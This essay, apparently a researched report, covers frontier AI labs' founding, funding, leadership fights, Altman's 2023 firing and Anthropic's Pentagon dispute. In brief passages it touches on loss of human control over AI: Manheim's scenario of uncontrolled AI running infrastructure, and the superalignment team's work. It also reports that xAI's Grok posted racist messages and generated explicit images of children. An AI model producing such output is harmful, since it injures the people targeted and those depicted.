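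The nonprofit promise helped make up for the lower pay. A for-profit startup in 2015 would have had to match Google's salaries. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and the draft admitted that the pay was low but said that "the goal and the structure are right". Openness helped with hiring too. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least for recruitment. The founders may well have meant what they promised, but they also knew that the promises helped them recruit.

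Musk's pledge mattered more than the money he gave. Brockman had planned to announce $100 million, but Musk thought that would sound hopeless next to Google's spending. He told Brockman to say $1 billion and said he would cover whatever others didn't provide. According to PBS, he gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, less than 4% of the $1 billion. In February 2016, Altman was asking him for $20 million a year for three years. In one exchange about donations, Musk answered that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction, according to Tech Emails.

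Other people could have supplied Musk's $38 million. Altman's first list of possible governors included Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, any of whom could have afforded it. In September 2016 Microsoft was also willing to sell OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Musk would have been harder to replace as a recruiter, because he offered to phone wavering candidates himself and could make a new lab look like a serious rival to Google. OpenAI might have started without him, but it would probably have been smaller and might have lost some of its best people to counteroffers.

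### The 2017 fight over control

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI progress depended mostly on ideas from top people and less on large computing clusters. By July 2017 he had changed his mind. He wrote that hardware set the limits on breakthroughs, and he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI models) to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware.

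Nobody in charge expected donors to pay for that. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) published emails and messages to show that Musk agreed to a for-profit company. OpenAI selected them while defending itself against his lawsuit, but they are hard to dismiss. Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure as early as November 2015. In July 2017 Brockman proposed moving to a for-profit the next year, and Musk replied that he had a tentative plan. In September Musk's wealth manager registered a company for the purpose.

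OpenAI's founders fell out over who would run it. Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares, according to a message from his associate Shivon Zilis. Altman testified that an early figure was 90%, DW reported. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, and his plan cut his influence to 25% as the board grew to 16 members.

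Brockman and Sutskever nearly agreed. They proposed a structure in which Musk would have a bare majority and they would have 11% each, according to Local News Matters' report on Brockman's testimony. But on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had realised only the day before that they were making a mistake. They admitted that they had let the hope of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had been ready to ignore the question of who would control AGI while Altman "stood his ground". Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

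Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive" to him (Fortune, 2026). Altman told the court that Musk had said he might pass the stake on to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Brockman's private journal makes the motives look more mixed. In 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). In November 2017 he wrote of Musk that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and that Musk could correctly say they hadn't been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him, as *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* recounts. In January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI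 should try its best to remain a nonprofit. He could have both feared a dictatorship and wanted to be rich, and Musk's departure was consistent with both motives.

The need for capital would probably have turned OpenAI into a for-profit no matter who controlled it, which fits the structural view. But competition did not decide who controlled it. Musk might have been in charge when it released ChatGPT if two people had kept ignoring their doubts for another day.

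Musk made one more attempt in January 2018, proposing to move OpenAI into Tesla with a starting budget of a billion dollars. The staff did not want to work at Tesla, and he left OpenAI's board the next month. That December he told the others that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that they needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should forget it.

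### Microsoft's billions

Musk was right about how much money OpenAI needed, but he thought only Tesla could provide it. Microsoft instead invested $1 billion in 2019 and eventually committed about $13 billion.

Altman wasn't desperate when he negotiated with Microsoft, and he could probably have raised a smaller sum elsewhere. At the start of 2018, Brockman reported a "very large appetite for investments" among the people he and Sutskever had approached. By December, Altman thought OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth, and he was already working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft.

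It is less clear who besides Microsoft would have invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, when it had no successful product. Google already had DeepMind and its own researchers. Without Microsoft, OpenAI might have built its large language models a year or two later, or given someone else control in exchange for computing power.

Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI probably had more counterfactual impact than its other $12 billion combined. Microsoft committed most of the $13 billion in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. Amazon and Google put billions into Anthropic over the next few years, so large technology companies were clearly willing to fund independent labs by then.

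### Anthropic and its first investors

Dario Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started a company that would train its own large models. They could instead have stayed and argued for more caution, moved to DeepMind, or set up a research institute to study other companies' models.

Anthropic announced its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Tallinn led it, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, which raised $580 million in April 2022. All three men were among the donors who feared AI catastrophe. An ordinary venture fund might have asked Amodei what the product was, the question that annoyed Hassabis. Mallaby told Ferriss that only three years earlier, Anthropic had been a "kooky" lab doing science experiments.

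Bankman-Fried's round would have been the hardest to replace, because few investors would have put that much into a company with no product. Anthropic would probably have survived without it, since its founders had helped build GPT-3, the most impressive language model of its day, but it would have trained its first large models later.

Replacing the founders would have been harder still. They had worked together on those models and were willing to leave together. If they had stayed, OpenAI would have kept some of its best researchers and some of its most determined internal critics. It might have been more careful as a result, or just advanced faster.

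Mallaby thinks Anthropic's commitment to safety helped its business because its staff tend to stay when other labs try to poach them. He also describes its approach to training as unusually imaginative. Besides prohibitions, Anthropic gives a model reasoned examples of moral dilemmas, much like a letter from a dead parent for a child to open at 18. Founders who wanted to make AI safer therefore also created one of the industry's strongest competitors. Whether that was good on balance depends on how much safer its models are and how much it has sped up its rivals.

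### The release of ChatGPT

Anthropic influenced its rivals before it had sold anything. By late 2022 it had built a chatbot but not released it. According to *Book review*, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT that November because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch. Until then most AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. Mallaby writes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. Hassabis described the situation to him as "wartime" five months later.

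This is a small example of a race that began with a mistake. The account is third-hand, from a reviewer's summary of a biographer's interviews, so exactly what part the rumour played is uncertain.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had a similar product ready, and Meta had briefly offered Galactica to the public that same month. Even without ChatGPT, somebody would probably have released a popular chatbot within a year or so. But Galactica stayed up for only three days, so a chatbot had to be good enough as well as public to become popular. If OpenAI had waited, other labs might have had a few more months to test their models before their investors and managers started to panic.

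Google responded by rushing out its own chatbot, Bard, and lost more than $100 billion in market value after a botched demonstration. It then merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, according to Huxiu.

### Whether people who feared AI sped it up

People who feared AI helped the leading labs at nearly every stage. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, and Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Musk and Altman created OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google with AGI. Critics conclude that these people did more than anyone else to bring about what they feared.

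David Manheim explores this idea in an imagined history in which Yudkowsky never speaks to any of the labs' founders, no prominent scientist worries about AI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Neural networks still beat older methods at recognising images in 2012, and engineers still invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to improve machine translation. But nobody talks about general intelligence. In 2021 cloud companies quietly begin selling "language parroting systems" for office work without safeguards, which they regard as the customer's responsibility.

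Manheim argues that without the worriers, AI would have come later and then advanced faster, with far less attention to safety. In this scenario, the largest models reach the scale of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, only in 2025, and the scale of GPT-4 in 2026. In 2027, companies spend billions on much better and more plentiful chips, and capabilities jump. By 2028, AI runs most of the infrastructure, and hardly anyone has studied how to control it.

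In Manheim's story, AI arrives later, but nobody uses the extra time to make it safer. He says a story isn't evidence, but this one usefully separates two claims that critics usually treat as one: that people worried about AI risk made AI arrive sooner, and that they made it more dangerous.

One reader replied that a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much more like ours, with AI perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess, science fiction was full of robot takeovers, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were forecasting machines as capable as people. Yudkowsky introduced founders to funders, but the reader argued that many similar people were looking for each other, so other pairs would have met a little later. Manheim answered that the reader was treating technology as predetermined. He pointed out that solar power stagnated for decades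 when investors lost interest, and he doubted that Microsoft or Facebook would have chosen to focus on language models.

In a July 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, more than 160 times as many as OpenAI. Google also published the transformer design that year. The hardware and the key idea would therefore have existed without OpenAI, which gives the reader's view some support. But OpenAI, with far fewer chips, was the lab that bet on making language models much larger, which gives some support to Manheim's. Hassabis had plenty of computing power, but he preferred systems that learn by trial and error, like the one that mastered the board game Go, and he underrated language models.

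Manheim's thought experiment also removes too much at once. Without the people who feared AI, at least one of the three labs might still have existed, because Hassabis had wanted to build powerful AI since he was 17 and Altman had ambitions besides preventing extinction. Founders like these might have had less reason to distrust one another and fewer colleagues who asked about the dangers.

### Effects on timing, rivals and safety culture

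The founders and first backers probably had a modest effect on timing. In Manheim's story, GPT-3.5's successors arrive about three or four years later than they actually did, while his critic guessed a delay of a year at most. The truth is probably between the two. Nosek's cheque, Microsoft's first billion and the decision to release ChatGPT each seem to have saved between a few months and two years. These gains overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the total. Once chips were powerful enough, some company with a large research budget was likely to find out what large language models could do.

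The number of rivals depended much more on particular people. Musk helped start OpenAI after losing DeepMind and founded xAI after losing OpenAI. Amodei's group left OpenAI because they no longer trusted Altman. Of the five companies that Field and colleagues count as frontier labs, three grew out of personal quarrels. Without those quarrels, Google and Meta would still have competed, and Microsoft and several Chinese companies probably would have too. Hassabis's hope for a single careful team was therefore never very realistic. But there might have been two or three leading American labs instead of five, and fewer labs would have found it easier to agree on limits. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. *Book review* questions this, because most of Mallaby's own evidence points to Altman and Musk.

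Founders probably affected safety culture more than timing, though this effect is the hardest to measure. Many of the labs' first hires had thought about loss of control before the labs had a product, and a company that saw AI as office software would have had little reason to recruit them. The founders' good intentions seem to have helped research more than decisions about when to launch. Some of what the early hires built lasted, including the methods for training models on human ratings, but the founders' informal restraint about releases ended after ChatGPT.

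Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to concentrate on Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company. Google has not appointed a separate chief executive for the lab to replace him, according to Huxiu. If the lab's safety research or releases change noticeably, that would be some evidence that its founder still mattered after 16 years, though Google's reorganisation could also be the cause.

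## Do the character and beliefs of leaders change safety decisions?

Outsiders have difficulty testing a leader's professed belief in safety until acting on it requires a sacrifice. Two disputes come close to such a test. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman because the directors no longer trusted him, and staff and investors got him reinstated within five days. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes. The government barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools, and the company sued.

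### Why OpenAI's board fired Altman

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that this was not feasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession. Sutskever took his concerns to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and they asked him for screenshots.

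Ilya Sutskever sent OpenAI board members a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Sam Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever sent it in a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, stating only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as Dupré (2026) recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

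Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman's firing for the *New Yorker* in April 2026, found no terrifying laboratory discovery by Sutskever, though people in Silicon Valley had wondered about one for years. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they described a long accumulation of small episodes, some of them trivial. Altman apparently told colleagues that he was a champion table tennis player, but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. (He says it was probably a joke.) Toner gave a similar account at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. She testified that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

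Many of the memo's examples had little to do with safety. Altman had told Sutskever and another senior researcher conflicting things about how he would run the company. Years earlier, Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman neither accepted nor rejected the demand. Sutskever thought the demand was unfair and blamed Altman for not refusing it outright, a complaint about evasive management that employees of any company might make.

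### The complaints that touched safety

In four episodes, the complaint about honesty also concerned a decision that affected safety.

| Episode | Complaint | Bearing on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | OpenAI launched it without consulting the board | Large in hindsight, because rivals rushed to release chatbots of their own |
| Use of GPT-4 in India | Altman did not tell the board about Microsoft's test | Small in itself, but Microsoft went ahead before an internal safety review |
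| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Altman misled a senior executive about whether the model needed a safety review | Unclear, because Sutskever did not know whether the review took place |
| Computing power for safety research, from mid-2023 | OpenAI promised a team far more than it delivered | Direct, because the team studied how to keep very advanced AI under control |

Shivon Zilis, a former director, made the complaint about ChatGPT. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. Her testimony also does not show that the directors would have stopped the launch, and hardly anyone expected a chatbot to set off a race.

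Microsoft used GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed. This internal group, separate from the board of directors, reviewed models before release. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model posed little danger but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of Keach Hagey's book about Altman, says the directors discovered, among other things, that he had not disclosed the test. Microsoft deployed the model, so the case against Altman is mostly about his failure to disclose this. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the episode among the red flags that led to the firing.

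The episode involving GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, is more serious. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". If she is right, Altman gave the executive responsible for the technology false information about a safeguard. Some reports, such as one by SarkariForms, seem to confuse this episode with the Indian test.

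Sutskever put this accusation in his memo, but he had heard it from Murati and never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and that in hindsight he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed it. Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as a paid expert on nonprofits. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports his opinion that a board cannot accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and misleads people about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. But Schizer assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of events.

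In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on preventing AI from disempowering or exterminating humanity. The team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation. This is the clearest case in which the priorities of OpenAI's leadership affected safety research, and the evidence concerns resources rather than a disputed conversation. It is less clear that Altman's character was the reason. ChatGPT had made computing power extremely valuable, and a more candid chief executive might also have cut the team's share and been open about it.

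Farrow also reported that OpenAI's leaders had once considered offering AGI to competing governments, including those of China and Russia, and that some employees threatened to quit over it. OpenAI says this was one of many ideas and never went ahead. The episode suggests that leaders were willing to consider something some of their staff thought reckless, and that staff objections may have helped stop it.

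### Altman's reply and Murati's evidence

Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Farrow found him more reflective in their interviews, where he talked about being a people pleaser and said he had changed over time. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI argued Musk had sued mainly to damage a competitor of xAI, his own AI company. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman also defended OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure as the only way to raise enough money to develop AI that was both powerful and safe.

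Altman told the *New Yorker* that much of traditional AI safety did not suit his "vibes", though OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. According to Marantz, he had recruited frightened researchers in OpenAI's early years by telling them he was as scared as they were. He may have changed his mind since, or he may have told them what they wanted to hear. Either way, people who joined because of the fear he expressed were relying on a position he did not keep.

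Altman's record also includes some safety measures. OpenAI publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness. Altman said the hire would help him sleep better.

Murati supplied much of the case against Altman, but she did not think it justified removing him. She testified that he said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person", and that he undermined her. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her. Yet Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she described her criticism as entirely about management. She wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and after the firing she pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

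Most of what Sutskever put to the board was about lying and infighting, which makes it hard to describe Altman's firing as a revolt by cautious people against a reckless one. Early reports leaned that way, including one in Fortune (2023), in which anonymous sources said that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit the harm. Sutskever may well have had such worries, since Marantz quotes him as doubting that Altman should have "his finger on the button".

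McCauley made the best argument that honesty is a safety issue anyway. When she joined the board in 2018, she believed its structure could resist pressure from investors. That required the company's leaders to keep the directors informed. A board's power to reverse a release is of little use if the directors learn about the release afterwards. By this argument, the Indian test mattered because the next undisclosed test might involve a dangerous model. McCauley said she expected the stakes "to get a lot higher". The reasoning is sound, but it meant employees had to accept losing a popular chief executive because of something he might conceal in future.

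### How staff and Microsoft reversed the decision

The directors made Murati interim chief executive. She soon began working to bring Altman back, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming company Twitch, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Meanwhile, McCauley testified, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

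OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her position was at least coherent, because OpenAI existed to make sure that AI benefited humanity, and closing the company might serve that purpose if it had become a danger. But it was a hard argument to make to people whose jobs were at stake, and Sutskever did not accept that OpenAI had become dangerous enough to justify closing it.

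That weekend the board also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner has publicly denied that she arranged the call or that the others favoured a merger. The talks ended almost immediately after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. If they had succeeded, Amodei might have run both companies.

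By Monday, more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned, and the total eventually passed 700. Sutskever signed too, three days after helping to fire Altman. He testified that he was trying to save the company and had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Fortune (2023) reported that investors led by Microsoft were also pushing for Altman's return. Altman returned five days after the firing, with a reconstituted board that no longer included Toner or McCauley.

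Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave credible by offering them jobs. If they had left, the directors would have kept control of a nonprofit with few researchers, while its former employees built the same kind of models inside an ordinary corporation. It is therefore far from clear that AI risk would have been lower if the board had refused the employees' demands.

The outcome partly supports the view that capital decides. The board had the legal power to fire Altman but lacked the staff and money to make the decision last. But if chief executives were interchangeable, investors and employees would have had little reason to fight for Altman, since Murati or Shear could have done the job. His personal influence over both groups made him too difficult to remove. A few other people also affected the outcome. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which side would win without realising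 that her own actions would determine it. Murati says OpenAI would probably have collapsed if she had not acted quickly.

Sutskever now thinks the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. He had relied on Murati's word without speaking to the other people his memo named, and he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". A better-prepared board might have had a public explanation ready, and perhaps Murati's agreement, before it acted, and that might have changed the outcome.

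Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. Two of them, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a law firm's investigation of the firing, which produced no written report. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team and Campbell's team, which worked on the risks of AGI, including concentration of power. Campbell left because she saw no other role there where she could do that work. She also said that OpenAI had been turning from research towards products for several years, so the failed removal was probably not the only cause of these changes. But the board lost two of its most sceptical members because of it.

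### What the 2026 verdict settled

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. He wanted $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, the removal of both men, and a return to the nonprofit structure. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that a nine-person jury unanimously rejected his claims on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation.

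The jurors decided Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises or whether Altman had lied to anyone. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because there was substantial evidence that Musk had sued too late.

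Altman kept his job and OpenAI kept its structure, so in practice the company won. But the verdict is not evidence for or against what Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley said about Altman's honesty.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Amodei had already seen a written safeguard fail. In 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating its first investment from Microsoft, his main safety demand was a clause in OpenAI's charter that would have required OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any company that came closer to building AGI safely. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had obtained the power to veto a merger with such a company. In his private notes from his years at OpenAI, he concluded that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

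By early 2026, Amodei's company, Anthropic, was supplying AI to the Pentagon but would not let its Claude models be used to launch autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance. Both limits bear on AI risk, because weapons that fire without a human decision can kill people through a software error, and cheap surveillance of a whole population would help a government entrench itself.

The dispute became public in February. President Trump barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, called the company a national security risk. Anthropic sued. OpenAI quickly replaced Anthropic by making its own deal with the Pentagon. Altman had publicly said he stood with Anthropic and it was right to keep these limits, but according to Marantz, he was privately negotiating for the same contract.

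This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the industry offers. Two companies with similar products, both dependent on investors and both planning to sell shares to the public, dealt with the same customer at about the same time. Anthropic gave up the business and OpenAI took it. Competition alone can't explain the difference, since both companies faced it. Their leaders' beliefs are a good explanation, but not the only one. OpenAI was being offered a rival's contract, whereas Anthropic would have had to abandon limits it had already committed to publicly, which is harder than never committing to them.

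Anthropic may also have gained from its refusal. Its reputation for safety helps it keep staff, if Mallaby is right, and some customers may prefer a supplier that stands up to a government. But Anthropic could not have known that those benefits would outweigh a federal ban. It had also accepted the loss before any judge could rule, so the lawsuit, which concerns whether the government acted lawfully, is not evidence of whether Anthropic meant what it said.

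The effect on AI risk is much less certain than the effect on Anthropic. The Pentagon had another supplier almost immediately. If OpenAI's contract allows the uses that Anthropic refused, the refusal mainly changed who supplied the technology. If OpenAI managed to keep similar limits, Anthropic's stand may have helped by making the issue public. A single lab's refusal greatly reduces the danger only when no comparable lab is willing to take its place.

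Marantz thinks that the rivalry between these men is often personal and petty, but that they also believe the stakes are existential, so almost anything seems worth doing to win. Strong beliefs about AI can therefore lead to opposite decisions. Someone who thinks AGI will determine humanity's future may refuse a dangerous contract, or may take it to keep a competitor from getting ahead.

### The June 2026 order

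Four months later, the government overruled Anthropic on a different kind of decision. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the withdrawal order as part of a de facto licensing system, even though an executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

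In February, officials could punish Anthropic for refusing their terms, but they still had to go to another company for what they wanted. In June they needed only compliance, and two models were off the market for 19 days. Officials seem much better at stopping a lab from releasing something than at making an unwilling lab provide it. The beliefs of a few people in Washington can therefore matter more to a release decision than the chief executive's.

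This power could reduce AI risk if officials use it to hold back models that are not ready. It could also increase the risk from concentration of power, because an administration could win unrelated concessions from a company by threatening to switch off its best products. The order lasted only a short time and the models came back, so it is weak evidence about whether officials could hold back a lab for a year while its rivals and foreign competitors kept going.

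### Musk on the witness stand and at xAI

Musk presented himself as a campaigner for AI safety at the trial against OpenAI. He said he had warned President Obama about AI in 2015, and that the people who build AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. xAI therefore does not meet the standard he set for AGI developers.

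William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, suggested that Musk worried more about AI whenever somebody else was in charge, though Savitt did not dispute that AI is dangerous. Much of Musk's record fits this claim. In 2017 he was willing to accept a for-profit OpenAI if he controlled it, and in March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, about two weeks after incorporating xAI. When Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a lab reports a model's dangers and test results, Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?", although xAI publishes an equivalent that it calls a model card.

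xAI's chatbot, Grok, has posted racist messages and generated explicit images of children. A former xAI engineer has sued the company, claiming it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok's safety and bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. That is one side's allegation. But even Campbell, whom Musk's own lawyers had called to criticise OpenAI, conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

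Musk did once spend his own money on his beliefs, donating about $38 million to OpenAI as a nonprofit and receiving no shares in return. He may sincerely think that AI could kill everyone. His conduct suggests that he also thinks the danger is much smaller when he is in control, and that belief gives him a reason to build AI faster.

### Calls to slow down

Anthropic's record is more mixed than the Pentagon dispute suggests. In February 2026, the month of the dispute, it backed away from its promise to pause, regardless of what competitors did, if protections were not ready. Both decisions fit Amodei's belief that a careful company needs to be at the frontier. Anthropic could bear losing the Pentagon as a customer, but a long pause on its own could have ended its place among the leading labs, which on his view would be almost self-defeating. An outsider could reasonably reply that if a company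 drops a safeguard when competitors get close, the safeguard is missing when it matters most.

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on the pace of AI. Amodei wrote an essay about pacing frontier AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment quoted it and wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits for the whole industry, which Altman called the most important thing the company had published in a while. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports both statements. In September, Newsroom America relayed a report that Altman and Amodei were both advocating a slowdown. OpenAI also said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers'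 safety warnings* (2026).

Leaders who race only because of their rivals should want an industry-wide limit, so their calls for one are some evidence that they are sincere. But such a limit would hurt each company far less than limiting itself alone, since no company would fall behind its rivals. It could even help the leading companies if the rules made it harder for newer ones to catch up. A company that proposes a limit also gives up nothing until others agree to it.

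The companies' actions in the meantime are better evidence. Anthropic says it delayed one recent model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, to allow more time for security. It also says it may hold back "even when it costs us". A company gives something up when it delays its own model, though a delay of a few days would mean much less than one of several months. OpenAI says it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. However, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three safety researchers in October, and that they warned their dismissal could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and from working with independent experts.

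### Which beliefs survived a cost

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the clearest case of a lab's leaders sticking to a stated belief when doing so was expensive. The delay in pre-training is a second case, if it was long enough to matter. Toner and McCauley also acted on their beliefs and lost their board seats, but their decision was reversed within a week.

Sutskever is harder to classify. He did not say under oath that he had been wrong about Altman. He signed the letter because he cared more about OpenAI's survival than about who ran it, and he left in 2024 to start another company. According to Marantz, he had earlier turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI, so he was willing to give up a great deal for a belief, but he was not willing to destroy the organisation he had helped to build.

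There is no comparable case involving Altman. The superalignment team did not get the computing power it was promised, and OpenAI got the Pentagon contract while he was publicly supporting Anthropic. OpenAI's new requirements would be a good test of his beliefs if they delayed a model the company badly wanted to sell.

Sutskever doubts that choosing better leaders would help much. He testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will, with very few exceptions, be very good at handling power, and that the choice will be "like choosing between different politicians". He thinks it would be very hard for a saint to get the job. If he is right, the competition to lead a lab removes many of the people who would sacrifice the most for their beliefs before they face these decisions.

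## Can employees change what their company does?

Many of the people who build frontier AI expect it to disrupt the lives of people with no say in it. When Jasmine Sun interviewed lab researchers off the record, she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs in a random American state and doesn't think much about AI. She told 80,000 Hours that almost all of them had no idea. They thought there would be few jobs left and that young people faced a painful transition. Libertarians and leftists gave much the same answer, as did people who disagreed about AI.

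Sun says it is not unusual for a lab researcher to put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 10%. She would probably not build something she thought was that dangerous, so she asked them why they did. The most common answer was that the benefits justify the risk: an end to disease, very cheap goods, and a life of leisure once AI does the work. Many also thought that somebody would build AGI anyway. A worried researcher at Anthropic, for example, can reason that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on if Anthropic stopped. People who think this way often add that they can make the technology safer from the inside, and that they might as well make some money. The money bothers Sun most, because hardly anyone else can protect themselves from AI by getting a job at OpenAI.

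A much smaller group doesn't mind if humans lose control. At one workshop, a man told Sun he was more worried that humans, whom he called "the monkeys", would still be running things after AGI.

Sun agrees that the "permanent underclass", meaning people left without wealth or bargaining power once AI does all the jobs, is partly an edgy joke that few researchers believe literally. She takes it seriously because it affects where people choose to work. A friend doing a PhD in AI at Berkeley told her that about half the cohort had decided to graduate early and join labs, and had picked dissertation topics that would help them get hired. Sun has also watched independent writers and policy advocates leave for the labs. One friend's estimate of one cohort is weak evidence, and high salaries alone might explain the moves. Whatever the reason, people who could have criticised the labs from outside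 now work for them, so it matters a lot whether they can make AI safer from the inside.

### What an employee can do

| Action | How it could change a decision | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a task | The company has to wait or find someone else | A colleague is often willing |
| Arguing internally | Managers hear of a danger before they decide | They can ignore it, and outsiders never find out |
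| Leaving | The company loses skill and may have to explain why | The company also loses a critic |
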